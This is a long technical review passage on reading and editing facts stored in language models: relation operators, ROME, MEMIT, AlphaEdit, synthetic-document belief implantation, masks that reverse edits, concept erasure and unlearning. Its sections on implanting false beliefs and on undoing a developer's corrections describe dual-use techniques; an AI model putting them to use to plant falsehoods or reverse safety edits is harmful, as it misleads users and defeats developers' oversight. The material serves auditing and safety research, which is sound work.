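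For a one-off check of what a model knows, asking it is usually better because this takes less effort and lets the model decline to answer. A readout is worth the extra effort when the model's answers and its hidden states may differ. This could happen because the prompt is misleading, because developers trained the model to refuse questions on a topic, or because the model encodes a fact but fails to recall it. Deliberate concealment would be the most important case, but none of these experiments tested it.

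### A minimal audit of stored facts

The controls in these studies can be combined into a procedure for an audit. It is a proposal, not an established protocol.

1. Ask the model first. Use several wordings, allow it to say "I don't know", let it reason before answering, and ask it to judge candidate answers. If the results settle the matter, stop there.

2. Check that the model's answers vary from subject to subject. Valer and colleagues use a collapse score for this:

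   > collapse = 1 − entropy of the average answer + average entropy of the answers

Entropy runs from 0, when the model puts all its probability on one option, to 1, when it spreads its probability evenly over the options. If the model puts all its probability on the same option for every input, both entropies are 0 and the score is 1. If it puts all its probability on one option each time, but its answers divide evenly among the options, the average answer has an entropy of 1 and the score is 0. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.91 when judging whether sentences express opinions. A readout can match answers like these without using any information about the sentence.

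3. Test the readout on subjects, including obscure ones, that played no part in building or tuning it.

4. Compare the result with the commonest answer and with a second baseline, a readout trained after shuffling the hidden states, so that each answer belongs to the wrong subject. Shuffling cut the F1 score of the probe of Valer and colleagues from 0.94 to 0.49 for truth on Llama, but made no difference for opinion on Gemma.

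5. Look at which objects the readout returns most often. Valer and colleagues found that one of their Jacobian operators strongly favoured "False" and another favoured "Arabic" and "Swahili". A simple count of the outputs would reveal such a bias.

6. Apply the readout to invented subjects of the same type, and set a confidence threshold that few of them reach. Then count how many facts the model demonstrably knows still pass it. If known and invented subjects pass at similar rates, a single reading is not evidence that the model holds the fact.

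7. Where a reading and an answer disagree, look for a second source of evidence. One can repeat the question without the surrounding text, supply the first token with its control, or use a nonlinear reader such as *Patchscopes* (2024), which inserts the hidden state into another prompt and lets the model continue.

The sixth step has the least evidence. Lu and colleagues fitted their maps to real subjects and counted hallucinations about invented ones, but they acknowledge that they didn't apply the maps to the invented subjects. That would require computing the map's output for Bolo-03459, checking whether it is also "Scorpius", and repeating this for the other invented subjects and for operators built from Jacobians.

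If the operator's outputs matched the models' invented answers, it would be tracking guesses as well as facts. If the outputs were weak and scattered, a confidence threshold might separate guesses from facts. One could test whether the linear scheme causes the guesses by removing from the hidden state the directions that *W* reads and seeing whether the model begins to decline to answer. The most informative cases would be those in which the model already declines. If the operator still returned "Scorpius" with high confidence in such a case, the auditor would be reading an object that the model had neither learned nor stated.

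## Does editing through a linear map change what a model believes?

Suppose an auditor is convinced that a model knows Miles Davis plays the trumpet, and wants it to believe that he plays the guitar. The auditor can change the hidden state at "Davis" during a single run, or change the model's weights, which affects every later run. Either edit might make the model answer "guitar" without changing the rest of its behaviour. Whether that changes what the model believes depends on what "belief" means.

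In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) count a model as believing an implanted fact more deeply the more it uses the fact in related tasks, keeps asserting it when challenged, and represents it internally like facts from ordinary training. By this definition, a model that believed Miles Davis was a guitarist would include guitars when planning an exhibition about him, and wouldn't drop the claim as soon as someone questioned it.

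### Edits that last for one run

In Hernandez and colleagues' causality test, an average of 81 per cent of edits to GPT-J's hidden states produced the intended new answer. Relations with faithful operators were generally easier to edit. The correlation between faithfulness and causality scores across relations was 0.84, but this is partly a result of tuning. The researchers chose the scaling factor *β* to make the two scores agree as closely as possible, and with *β* at 1 the correlation was only 0.58. They also chose the layer and pseudoinverse rank that made edits work best for each relation. When they chose these settings for faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74.

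Edits often work even where the operator predicts the model's answers poorly. For a person's occupation, faithfulness was 41 to 46 per cent, depending on the wording of the prompt, but 55 to 58 per cent of edits succeeded. To see how, suppose the model answers "guitar" when a number *x* in the hidden state is positive, and "trumpet" otherwise. For Miles Davis, *x* is −2. An operator that computes *x* + 3 gets 1, so it wrongly predicts "guitar". But it correctly predicts that a higher *x* favours "guitar", and raising *x* by more than 2 changes the model's answer to "guitar".

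The model in this example uses a threshold, which isn't linear, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the later layers compute the answer the way the operator does.

Hernandez and colleagues ruled out one trivial explanation, that the edit writes the answer into the subject's position for later layers to copy. They replaced the subject's hidden state with either the final-layer state *o*′ or the vector for the new object's token. Neither replacement behaved like the operator's edit, which closely matched the effect of copying in another subject's whole hidden state.

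That resemblance raises a different problem. The target *o*′ comes from another subject, so the edit may give Miles Davis other attributes of Cat Stevens besides his instrument. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-J gives "closed" as the past tense of "close" before the edit and "walked" after it. An edit that turned the verb "close" into "walk" would produce the same answer and would pass the causality test.

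Hernandez and colleagues also read some of the longer texts that GPT-J produced after edits. After one edit changed Siri's creator from Apple to Google, GPT-J later wrote that Siri had become a success within Google Maps. The model could simply have continued from the word "Google", which was already in the text by then, so this statement may not be a consequence of the new fact, though it looks like one.

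The old fact also remains elsewhere in the same run, because the edit changes one hidden state at one layer, and the states at earlier layers still describe the original subject. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that attention carries this information forward to other positions, which would explain why even replacing the subject's entire state fails in late layers.

### What REMEDI's edits achieve

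REMEDI learns its edits from examples and needs no relation operator. To test it, Hernandez, Li and Andreas gave GPT-J a sentence from someone's biography that identified the person only by first name, and asked which of 28 occupations the person had. GPT-J ranked the right one first 55 per cent of the time. When they also used REMEDI to add the sentence's content to the hidden state for the name, accuracy rose to 71 per cent. The information was in the prompt both times, so the edit corrected cases in which GPT-J had failed to use it. When they removed the sentence from the prompt, the edit alone raised accuracy from 5 to 66 per cent.

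The next experiment tests whether REMEDI can override facts that GPT-J learned in training. It uses CounterFact, a dataset of false replacement facts, such as a new sport for the footballer Megan Rapinoe. The table compares REMEDI with stating the new fact in the prompt and with ROME, a method that changes the model's weights. Consistency measures how closely the model's text resembles Wikipedia passages about other subjects that really have the new attribute. Essence measures how similar the model's descriptions of the subject are before and after the edit.

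| Method | New object more probable than old | Consistency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|
| new fact in the prompt | 80.2% | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2% | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100% | 43.0 | 27.0 |

REMEDI was more reliable than the prompt but changed more about the subject. After an edit that changed Leonhard Euler's field from mathematics to opera, GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice. Hernandez, Li and Andreas point out that opera is more strongly associated with Italy than with Switzerland, so the new birthplace might be a reasonable inference from the new fact. But composers can be born in Switzerland, and an auditor who wanted to change only Euler's profession would call the new birthplace damage. The essence score falls whether the change is a reasonable inference or damage.

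REMEDI did less well at predicting which facts GPT-J would get wrong. Its predictions correlated at 0.26 with the model's errors, compared with 0.93 for a classifier trained on labelled errors.

### Rewriting a single matrix

A permanent edit requires changing the weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one MLP.

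An MLP's last step multiplies a vector *k* by a matrix *A* to produce its update, *v* = *Ak*. This step is exactly linear because the MLP applies its nonlinear function earlier, when it computes *k*. ROME treats *A* as an associative memory, in which the key *k* identifies a subject and the value *v* holds facts about it.

Let the columns of *K* be the keys for everything the matrix should remember, and the columns of *V* the corresponding values. If *A* stores these pairs with the smallest possible squared error, ‖*AK* − *V*‖², then setting the derivative to zero gives

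> *AC* = *VK*ᵀ, where *C* = *KK*ᵀ

To edit Miles Davis's instrument, we want a new matrix *Â* that returns a chosen value *v*\* for his key *k*\* and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as possible. This means minimising ‖*ÂK* − *V*‖² subject to *Âk*\* = *v*\*. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds one unknown vector *λ* for the constraint:

> *ÂC* = *VK*ᵀ + *λk*\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (*Â* − *A*)*C* = *λk*\*ᵀ, so *Â* = *A* + *λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ. The constraint then determines *λ*, and the result is

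> *Â* = *A* + (*v*\* − *Ak*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so its rank is 1. If all the keys had length one and were at right angles to each other, the matrix would reduce to the correction given earlier for random subject vectors.

Real keys overlap, so ROME uses *C*⁻¹ to attach the new fact mainly to what is unusual about the edited subject's key. Suppose each key has two numbers, *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Miles Davis's key is *k*\* = (1, 1). The first number is large for many subjects. Since *C*⁻¹*k*\* is (0.01, 1), a subject with the key (1, 0) receives about 1 per cent of the change meant for Miles Davis, and a subject with the key (0, 1) receives about 99 per cent.

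Nobody has a list of the keys a trained model uses, so ROME estimates *C* from Wikipedia text. It gets *k*\* by averaging over several texts that mention the subject. It finds *v*\* by searching for an output vector that makes the whole model give the new answer.

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), inserts many facts at once. It minimises the squared error on old and new pairs together. With the new keys as the columns of *K*\* and the new values as the columns of *V*\*, the same algebra gives

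> *Â* = *A* + (*V*\* − *AK*\*)*K*\*ᵀ(*C* + *K*\**K*\*ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT no longer forces the matrix to return the new values exactly, and it spreads the change over several neighbouring layers.

AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger protection to the old pairs. It multiplies the planned change Δ by a projection *P* that turns every old key into zero:

> (*A* + Δ*P*)*K* = *AK* + Δ*PK* = *AK*

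The directions that *P* keeps are called the null space of the old keys. In the two-number example, if the second number were zero for every other subject, *P* would keep that number and discard the first. Real keys have at least a small component in nearly every direction, so AlphaEdit has to treat the weakest directions as empty. The guarantee covers only keys in the sample. A new fact can't be inserted if its key has no component in the null space.

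All three methods rely on linearity only in one kind of weight matrix, and multiplying by a matrix is always linear. They also assume that this matrix works as a memory of separate facts, which is debatable. A relation operator is a linear approximation of everything the later layers do to a subject's hidden state. ROME doesn't need those layers to be linear, because its search for *v*\* runs through them as they are. Its derivation applies both to a company's CEO, for which relation operators fail, and to a country's capital, for which they work. Even a perfect operator for musicians and their instruments would not supply *A*, *k*\* or *v*\*.

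### Success in the wrong place

ROME uses causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's embedding so that the model loses the answer, then restores the internal values from a clean run one at a time to find which ones bring the answer back. Restoring the MLPs in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, had the largest effect.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing where a model stores a fact also shows where to edit it. For each fact, it compared the tracing results with the success of edits at different layers. When the edit replaced one fact with another, the tracing results were essentially no help in choosing which MLP layer to edit. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing gave no sign that the model stored the fact.

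With any method in this section, an edit succeeds if the rest of the network responds to the change, which it may do regardless of where the original fact came from. An auditor therefore can't treat a successful ROME edit as evidence that the edited matrix stored the fact, or a successful hidden-state edit as proof that the relation operator describes the model's own procedure.

### Damage to the subject's other facts

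ROME's formula contains a key for Miles Davis but no term for the relation "plays the instrument". In "Miles Davis plays the", the model computes the key at "Davis", before it processes "plays". The key is the same if the sentence continues "was born in", so the edited matrix outputs the guitar vector there too. A careful choice of *v*\* might keep the edit from affecting the model's answer about his birthplace, but the formula does not ensure this.

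*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how editing one fact about a subject affects a model's answers about other facts. In the paper's illustration, editing a model to say that the German footballer Marco Reus is a British citizen also makes it say that his wife is British. The test checked whether the model still rated its old answers about each edited subject above the newly inserted object. It used only facts for which the model did so before the edit. After a ROME edit, the old answer still ranked higher in 41 per cent of cases on GPT-2 XL, 49 per cent on GPT-J and 54 per cent on Llama-2.

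Effects on other subjects were much smaller. For similar subjects, GPT-J favoured the right object over the inserted one in 83.7 per cent of cases before editing and 79.4 per cent afterwards. Hernandez, Li and Andreas report almost the same score for ROME, 79.1, and conclude that ROME changes facts about related subjects about 21 per cent of the time. If their test resembled that of Liu and colleagues, most of those failures existed before the edit.

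Liu and colleagues propose editing at the last token of the prompt instead, in a later layer, where the hidden state reflects both the relation and the subject. On GPT-J this preserved 83 per cent of the subject's other facts, up from 49 per cent. But the model gave the new fact on only 74 per cent of reworded prompts, compared with 99 per cent for ROME, and the score for other subjects fell to 65.5 per cent.

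That last score depends on an extra term in the formula, which adds the keys of other subjects with the same relation to those the edit should preserve. When Liu and colleagues left the term out, the score was far worse, at 23.7 per cent. Moving the edit had mostly changed which facts it damaged. An edit at the subject's token damages the subject's other relations, while an edit at the end of the prompt damages the same relation for other subjects.

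### Consequences that should follow

Editing one fact should also change some related facts. If a model learns that a woman has a different husband, it should also name her as that man's wife. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) calls these ripple effects and tests for them with a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. The leading methods for changing weights failed to update related facts consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt scored best.

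ROME's derivation gives a reason to expect this failure. The question about the new husband's wife has him as its subject, so it has a different key. ROME changes the output for *k*\* and disturbs the outputs for all other keys as little as possible, including those that ought to change. AlphaEdit protects those other outputs even more strictly. Later layers would have to compute any consequence of the edit from the edited output, and the model may never produce that output when processing the reversed question.

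The best evidence that editing one fact can also change the facts that follow from it comes from small models trained on one very regular subject. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented 1,000 families of ten people each, linked by eight relations such as husband, mother and son. They trained models on all the facts about half of the families. For the other half, they left out who everyone's father and mother were, which a model could infer from the facts about sons, daughters and marriages.

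Every model learned its training facts perfectly, but many couldn't infer the missing parents. This failure to get from "B is A's son" to "A is B's father" is called the reversal curse. Whether a model had it depended on chance and on weight decay, a penalty for large weights during training. All models failed when weight decay was weak, but some got nearly every missing parent right when it was stronger.

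Kim and colleagues then looked for a structure in the hidden states that might explain the difference. Their bilinear probe scores how well a subject's hidden state *s* and a candidate object's hidden state *o* fit a relation with the matrix *M*:

> score = *s*ᵀ*Mo*

"Bilinear" means linear in each vector while the other is fixed. A relation is easy to reverse because *s*ᵀ*Mo* = *o*ᵀ*M*ᵀ*s*. If *M* scores husbands, its transpose *M*ᵀ should score wives. Relations also combine by multiplication, so the product of the matrices for "husband" and "mother" should identify a person's father, who in these families is the mother's husband.

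In a model without the reversal curse, the bilinear probe identified the right person more than 95 per cent of the time in the best layer, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among family members of the right type. The transposed and multiplied matrices also worked well. In a model with the curse, the probe's accuracy was low in every layer.

Kim and colleagues then replaced 50 husbands in each model, one at a time, by further training a single layer's MLP output matrix. The models almost always learned the new husband, whether or not they had the curse. But only models without the curse reliably updated the new husband's wife and children, and the children's father. These models also kept more of the unrelated facts intact. Across models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in how well edits spread to these dependent facts.

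Relation operators failed this test. Kim and colleagues computed them from Jacobians, much as Hernandez and colleagues had, and the operators' accuracy was near or below 33 per cent even in the model without the curse. So in these models, edits to a relation could spread correctly even when it had no usable operator.

The bilinear probe isn't evidence against linear structure in general, though. For a given relation, it multiplies the subject's hidden state by a matrix and compares the result with each candidate's hidden state at the same layer. A relation operator instead has to predict the final-layer state from which the model writes the answer. The probe also had the advantage of learning from 1,250 people, while each operator used ten examples.

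The structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9 of 12, but edits to layers 1 to 4 spread best, so the location of the structure was again a poor guide to where to edit. Kim and colleagues suggest that edits have to be made where the model forms the representation, before later layers use it.

The link between bilinear structure and whether edits spread is a correlation. Strong weight decay may have led some models to learn the rules of family relationships, and those rules could have produced both the bilinear structure and the consistent edits. Kim and colleagues didn't remove the structure from a working model to see whether edits stopped spreading. They also acknowledge that nobody has checked whether large pretrained models have such structure, and that different kinds of knowledge may take different forms.

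### Direct edits and synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger pretrained model: AlphaEdit, a persuasive system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation), and synthetic document finetuning. In synthetic document finetuning, another language model writes 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that present the false fact as true. The target model then trains on these documents along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

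The facts ranged from plausible news to a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, not 350°F. To see whether the models applied this, Slocum and colleagues had them write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. A separate language model judged whether each response was consistent with the true or the false version of the fact.

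AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without giving the model a coherent account of it. Models with a system prompt used the false fact in related tasks, but often abandoned it when told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against it over four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents used the false facts and usually defended them, except for the most absurd ones. A model trained to believe in the inverse cube law used it in physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

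The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which replaces one object with another, because each of the 24 facts was a detailed story that Slocum and colleagues had to divide into single-sentence edits. The documents described a world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications, so a model trained on them may have learned some of these directly instead of working them out. Still, the tests of coding and estimation looked very different from the documents, and Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a major reason for their success.

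Linear probes gave a less clear picture of belief than the conversations did. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe generally classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Yet the prompted models gave up the false claims under pressure, so when a probe classifies a claim as true, that doesn't establish that the model will keep believing it when challenged.

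In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes on labelled examples of both and always tested them on a fact left out of training. The probes still caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed the most plausible ones implanted through synthetic documents, including every false event dated after the model's training data ended.

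A model may believe an implanted fact even when a probe can identify it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected that difference.

### Edits that one mask can undo

Edits to weights also leave the old fact recoverable. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited three models with ROME and MEMIT, then trained a single mask, which sets chosen entries of the edited matrix to zero, to restore the original answers. They trained the mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on others.

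| Method | Model | Entries set to zero | Unseen edits reversed | Original top answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the old object becomes more probable than the new one. The last column shows how often the model's top answer matched the unedited model's. MEMIT changes several layers, but masking one of them was enough.

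The mask contains no information about the individual test facts, so the original answers must have come from the rest of the model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact without overwriting it. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited MLP's contribution to the answer about 35 times larger than normal. Attention in later layers then gave this signal extra weight, while the later MLPs behaved much as before. The mask removed the excess attention. When the mask was active while ROME computed an edit, the edit's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

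The edited models were also unusually confident. GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 4.5 per cent, but gave those inserted by ROME 87 per cent. The edited model therefore represents the new fact very differently from other facts, which might help an auditor spot the edit. Other researchers have detected edits from hidden states, and Holmov and colleagues suggest that the common mechanism may explain why this works, though they didn't build a detector themselves.

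The unseen edits in the test came from the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask might not work on other kinds of fact. The mask also slightly worsened LLaMA's predictions of ordinary text. The experiments didn't cover AlphaEdit or synthetic documents, whose changes may be harder to undo.

Someone with access to an edited model's weights could use a mask to restore facts after a malicious edit, or to undo a developer's correction. Training the mask requires examples of edits with known original answers, but anyone with an unedited model of the same type can produce them.

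### The missing test

None of these studies tested whether a relation's linearity predicts how well its edits spread in a pretrained model. The causality score doesn't measure this because it covers only the first token of the new answer. Kim and colleagues measured both structure and spreading, but they compared models they had trained themselves, whereas an auditor needs to compare relations within one existing model.

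To test this, researchers could edit the same number of facts in relations with very different faithfulness scores, such as capitals and CEOs. They would keep only the edits that succeed on the original question, then ask the model reversed questions and questions about consequences, such as which city hosts a country's parliament after an edit changes its capital. They would also count unwanted changes, since an edit that alters everything about a subject would produce some of the right consequences by accident. Repeating the experiment with hidden-state edits, AlphaEdit and synthetic documents would show whether the results depend on the editing method.

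The comparison would have to account for how often each fact appears in training text, because Merullo and colleagues found that frequent facts tend to have better linear operators, and a model may also have learned more about their consequences. It should also include the bilinear probe, which predicted spreading in the family models when relation operators did not. If faithfulness still predicted spreading after these adjustments, an auditor could use operators to decide which facts are safe to edit directly and which require training the model on documents.

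## Does erasing the linear trace remove the knowledge?

Knowledge edits replace one object with another. Sometimes a developer only wants to remove information, such as someone's home address or a technique for making a virus more infectious.

Removing knowledge could mean three things. In linear erasure, the developer changes hidden states so that no linear probe can detect a property in them. In full erasure, no probe of any kind can detect it. In unlearning, the developer changes the weights so that the model no longer has the knowledge. Only linear erasure has a complete mathematical solution, and achieving it is weak evidence of full erasure or unlearning.

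### Making the averages equal

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) solve this in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure). They count linear erasure as complete when no linear reader can beat a constant guess, which gives the same probabilities for everyone. They prove that this happens exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. For instruments, the average hidden state for trumpeters has to equal the average for guitarists, for tubists and so on.

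The proof uses two facts. A linear reader's average score over all trumpeters equals its score for the average trumpeter. If the error measure is convex, as the usual one for training probes is, the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average. A linear reader therefore can't do better than it would if every trumpeter had the average trumpeter's hidden state and every guitarist had the average guitarist's. If those two averages coincide, everyone would then get the same score, so the reader can't beat a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a reader can beat the constant guess by putting a little weight on the direction in which they differ.

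Suppose half of the musicians play the trumpet and half play the guitar. Three quarters of the trumpeters play jazz, and three quarters of the guitarists play rock. The first number in each musician's hidden state is 1 for trumpet and −1 for guitar, and the second is 1 for jazz and −1 for rock.

| Musicians | Share | Hidden state | First number deleted | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jazz trumpeters | 37.5% | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
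| rock trumpeters | 12.5% | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1.5) |
| jazz guitarists | 12.5% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| rock guitarists | 37.5% | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −0.5) |

If a relation operator uses only the first number, an auditor relying on it would delete only that number. The second number would still average 0.5 for trumpeters and −0.5 for guitarists, so a linear classifier could still guess the instrument from the genre. LEACE brings both averages to 0.

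For two classes, let *d* be the difference between the class averages, *m* the overall average, and *C* the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the hidden state vary together. LEACE computes

> score(*s*) = *d*ᵀ*C*⁻¹(*s* − *m*) / (*d*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*d*)
>
> new *s* = *s* − score(*s*) × *d*

Dividing by *d*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*d* makes the two classes' average scores differ by 1, so subtracting the score times *d* removes exactly the difference between their average hidden states. Other linear scores with this property would also work, but Belrose and colleagues prove that this one changes the hidden states least, measured by average squared distance. In the example, *d* is (2, 1), and LEACE moves every trumpeter by (−1, −0.5) and every guitarist by (1, 0.5).

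The auditor needs labelled examples to compute *d*, *m* and *C*, but can then apply the formula to any musician without knowing which instrument that person plays. Whether LEACE is better than deleting the first number depends on the purpose. An employer who wants a hiring classifier to ignore gender also has to remove clues to gender, but someone who only wants a model to forget musicians' instruments may prefer to leave the genre information unchanged.

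The guarantee also covers only linear predictors and convex losses. All four values in the last column are different (0.5 and −1.5 for trumpet, 1.5 and −0.5 for guitar), so a nonlinear probe can still identify every musician's instrument. Even a linear rule can do better than chance. "Positive means trumpet" is right for 75 per cent of these musicians, which the theorem allows because accuracy isn't a convex loss. A linear probe trained in the usual way would miss this rule and settle on the constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) raises a similar problem with AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Here AUROC would be 56 per cent, while an uninformative score would give 50.

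The product *ab* is a starker case. If all four combinations of *a* and *b* are equally common, the pairs with *ab* = 1, which are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average to (0, 0), and so do the pairs with *ab* = −1, which are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Because the averages already match, LEACE leaves every hidden state unchanged. But anyone can still compute *ab* exactly by reading *a* and *b* with linear maps and multiplying them, and a later layer of the model could do the same.

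### What linear erasure costs a working model

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using hidden states from BERT, an older text encoder, to predict each person's profession. After they erased gender, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, and accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. A measure of the gap in how well the profession classifier worked for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

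With a new profession classifier trained on the erased states, however, the inequality rose again to 0.158. One possible reason is that LEACE equalises the averages for men and women overall, but not within individual professions such as nursing or surgery.

Erasing a property at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can recompute it from what remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE to the input of every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and measured how well the model then predicted ordinary text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

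| Model | Unchanged | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the models evidently rely on linearly encoded information about parts of speech. With that information erased, Pythia did worse than a predictor based only on how common each word is. SAL, an older method, can give the same guarantee as LEACE but doesn't make the smallest possible change, and it did more damage to every model. An auditor who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech.

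Nearly every word a model writes depends on parts of speech, so erasing part-of-speech information is an extreme case. Belrose and colleagues say that concept scrubbing still needs testing on much narrower concepts.

### Nonlinear readers

One way to extend linear erasure is to add products and other combinations of entries to the hidden state, then erase linearly from the longer vector. If *ab* were among the added entries, its average would differ between the two classes, and the erasure would remove that difference. Kernel methods make this practical by working with a very large set of combinations without listing them. Each kernel corresponds to a different set.

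In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) used several kernels to erase gender from GloVe word vectors, then trained a network to turn the results back into ordinary vectors. Before the erasure, classifiers could distinguish male-associated from female-associated words with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Afterwards, classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the erasure averaged between 49 and 75 per cent, depending on the kernel. But a neural network with one hidden layer scored 97 per cent, whichever kernel the researchers had used. Changing only the settings of a polynomial kernel brought a classifier's accuracy back to 98 per cent.

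Full erasure requires the hidden state to be statistically independent of the property, so that seeing the state never changes the odds of any class. The whole distribution of hidden states must therefore match across classes, not only the average. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that this is generally impossible without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could encode the property as if it were encrypted. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which learns projections to match the distributions, still describes the problem as largely open.

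Two methods from 2026 directly aim to make the hidden state independent of the property. One is Obliviator, from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026). It uses a measure of whether any smooth function of the hidden state correlates with any function of the property. In theory, this measure is zero only if the two are independent. Obliviator reduces it over many small rounds while trying to keep other information readable. In the paper's main comparisons, nonlinear readers stayed 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods, but fell to about chance after Obliviator.

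Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder that turns the hidden state *s* into an erased vector *z*, and a decoder that has to rebuild *s* from *z* and the class:

> loss = average of ‖*s* − decoder(*z*, class)‖² + *λ* × dependence between *z* and the class

If the decoder rebuilds *s* perfectly, *z* keeps everything in *s* except possibly the class. If *z* is also independent of the class, no reader can recover the class from it. Simai and colleagues prove that these two conditions together are sufficient, but training may not achieve either. The proof also assumes that everything else in the hidden state is independent of the property.

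The table compares what the methods promise and how well a classifier could still predict professions from BERT's hidden states after they erased gender.

| Method | Protection | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | proof against linear readers, for convex losses | 77%, from 79% |
| Kernel erasure | worked mainly against the same kernel | 74%, from 77% |
| Obliviator | independence, if its measure reaches zero | 56%, or 61% with profession labels |
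| Encoder and decoder | independence, under ideal conditions | 74% |

Simai and colleagues themselves measured the figures in the last two rows, at a gender accuracy of about 56 per cent, close to chance. The other figures come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

How much other information is lost also depends on the model. On states from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, Obviliator erased gender with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions, provided it was given profession labels showing what to preserve. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects how a particular model has mixed the two properties, and not necessarily a link between them in the world. They also found that the loss was greater when the training sample was skewed, for instance when 80 per cent of the happy messages came from one group and 80 per cent of the sad ones from another.

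Both new methods output vectors for a separate classifier. The later layers of a language model were not trained on such vectors, so an auditor can't simply put them back into the model. Simai and colleagues fed decoded states back into Qwen2.5-7B to make its writing less toxic, but they set the property to "non-toxic" instead of erasing it.

Full erasure may be the wrong aim for individual facts. Miles Davis's instrument follows from his identity, which breaks the assumption that the rest of the hidden state is independent of the property. A reader that can identify him from the hidden state can look up "trumpet" in a list of musicians and their instruments. Making the state independent of the instrument would therefore require making him unrecognisable. A more sensible aim would be to stop readers that don't already know what the subject plays from recovering it from the hidden state.

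### What stays in the weights

Erasing a property from hidden states doesn't change the weights that produced it. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, separates methods that update the weights from methods that intervene while the model runs. It warns that the second kind may suppress an output but leave the underlying representation intact.

Updating the weights may not remove the knowledge either. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a strict definition of removal. If the true answer to a question had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. For example, nobody should be able to tell from the weights whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

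To test this, they used sets of facts that give few clues to one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts in a set, retrained it on four fifths of them, and asked about the remaining fifth. If the model answered correctly, it must have kept the information, because the other facts couldn't have taught it the answers.

They tried three unlearning methods. The first trained the model to do worse on the unwanted facts, the second trained it on wrong answers, and the third, RMU, disrupted its hidden states on unwanted topics. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy on the remaining fifth returned to at least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy after the same further training. That ratio includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80 per cent on four-option questions, a ratio of 88 per cent would mean that about 83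 per cent of its advantage over guessing remained.

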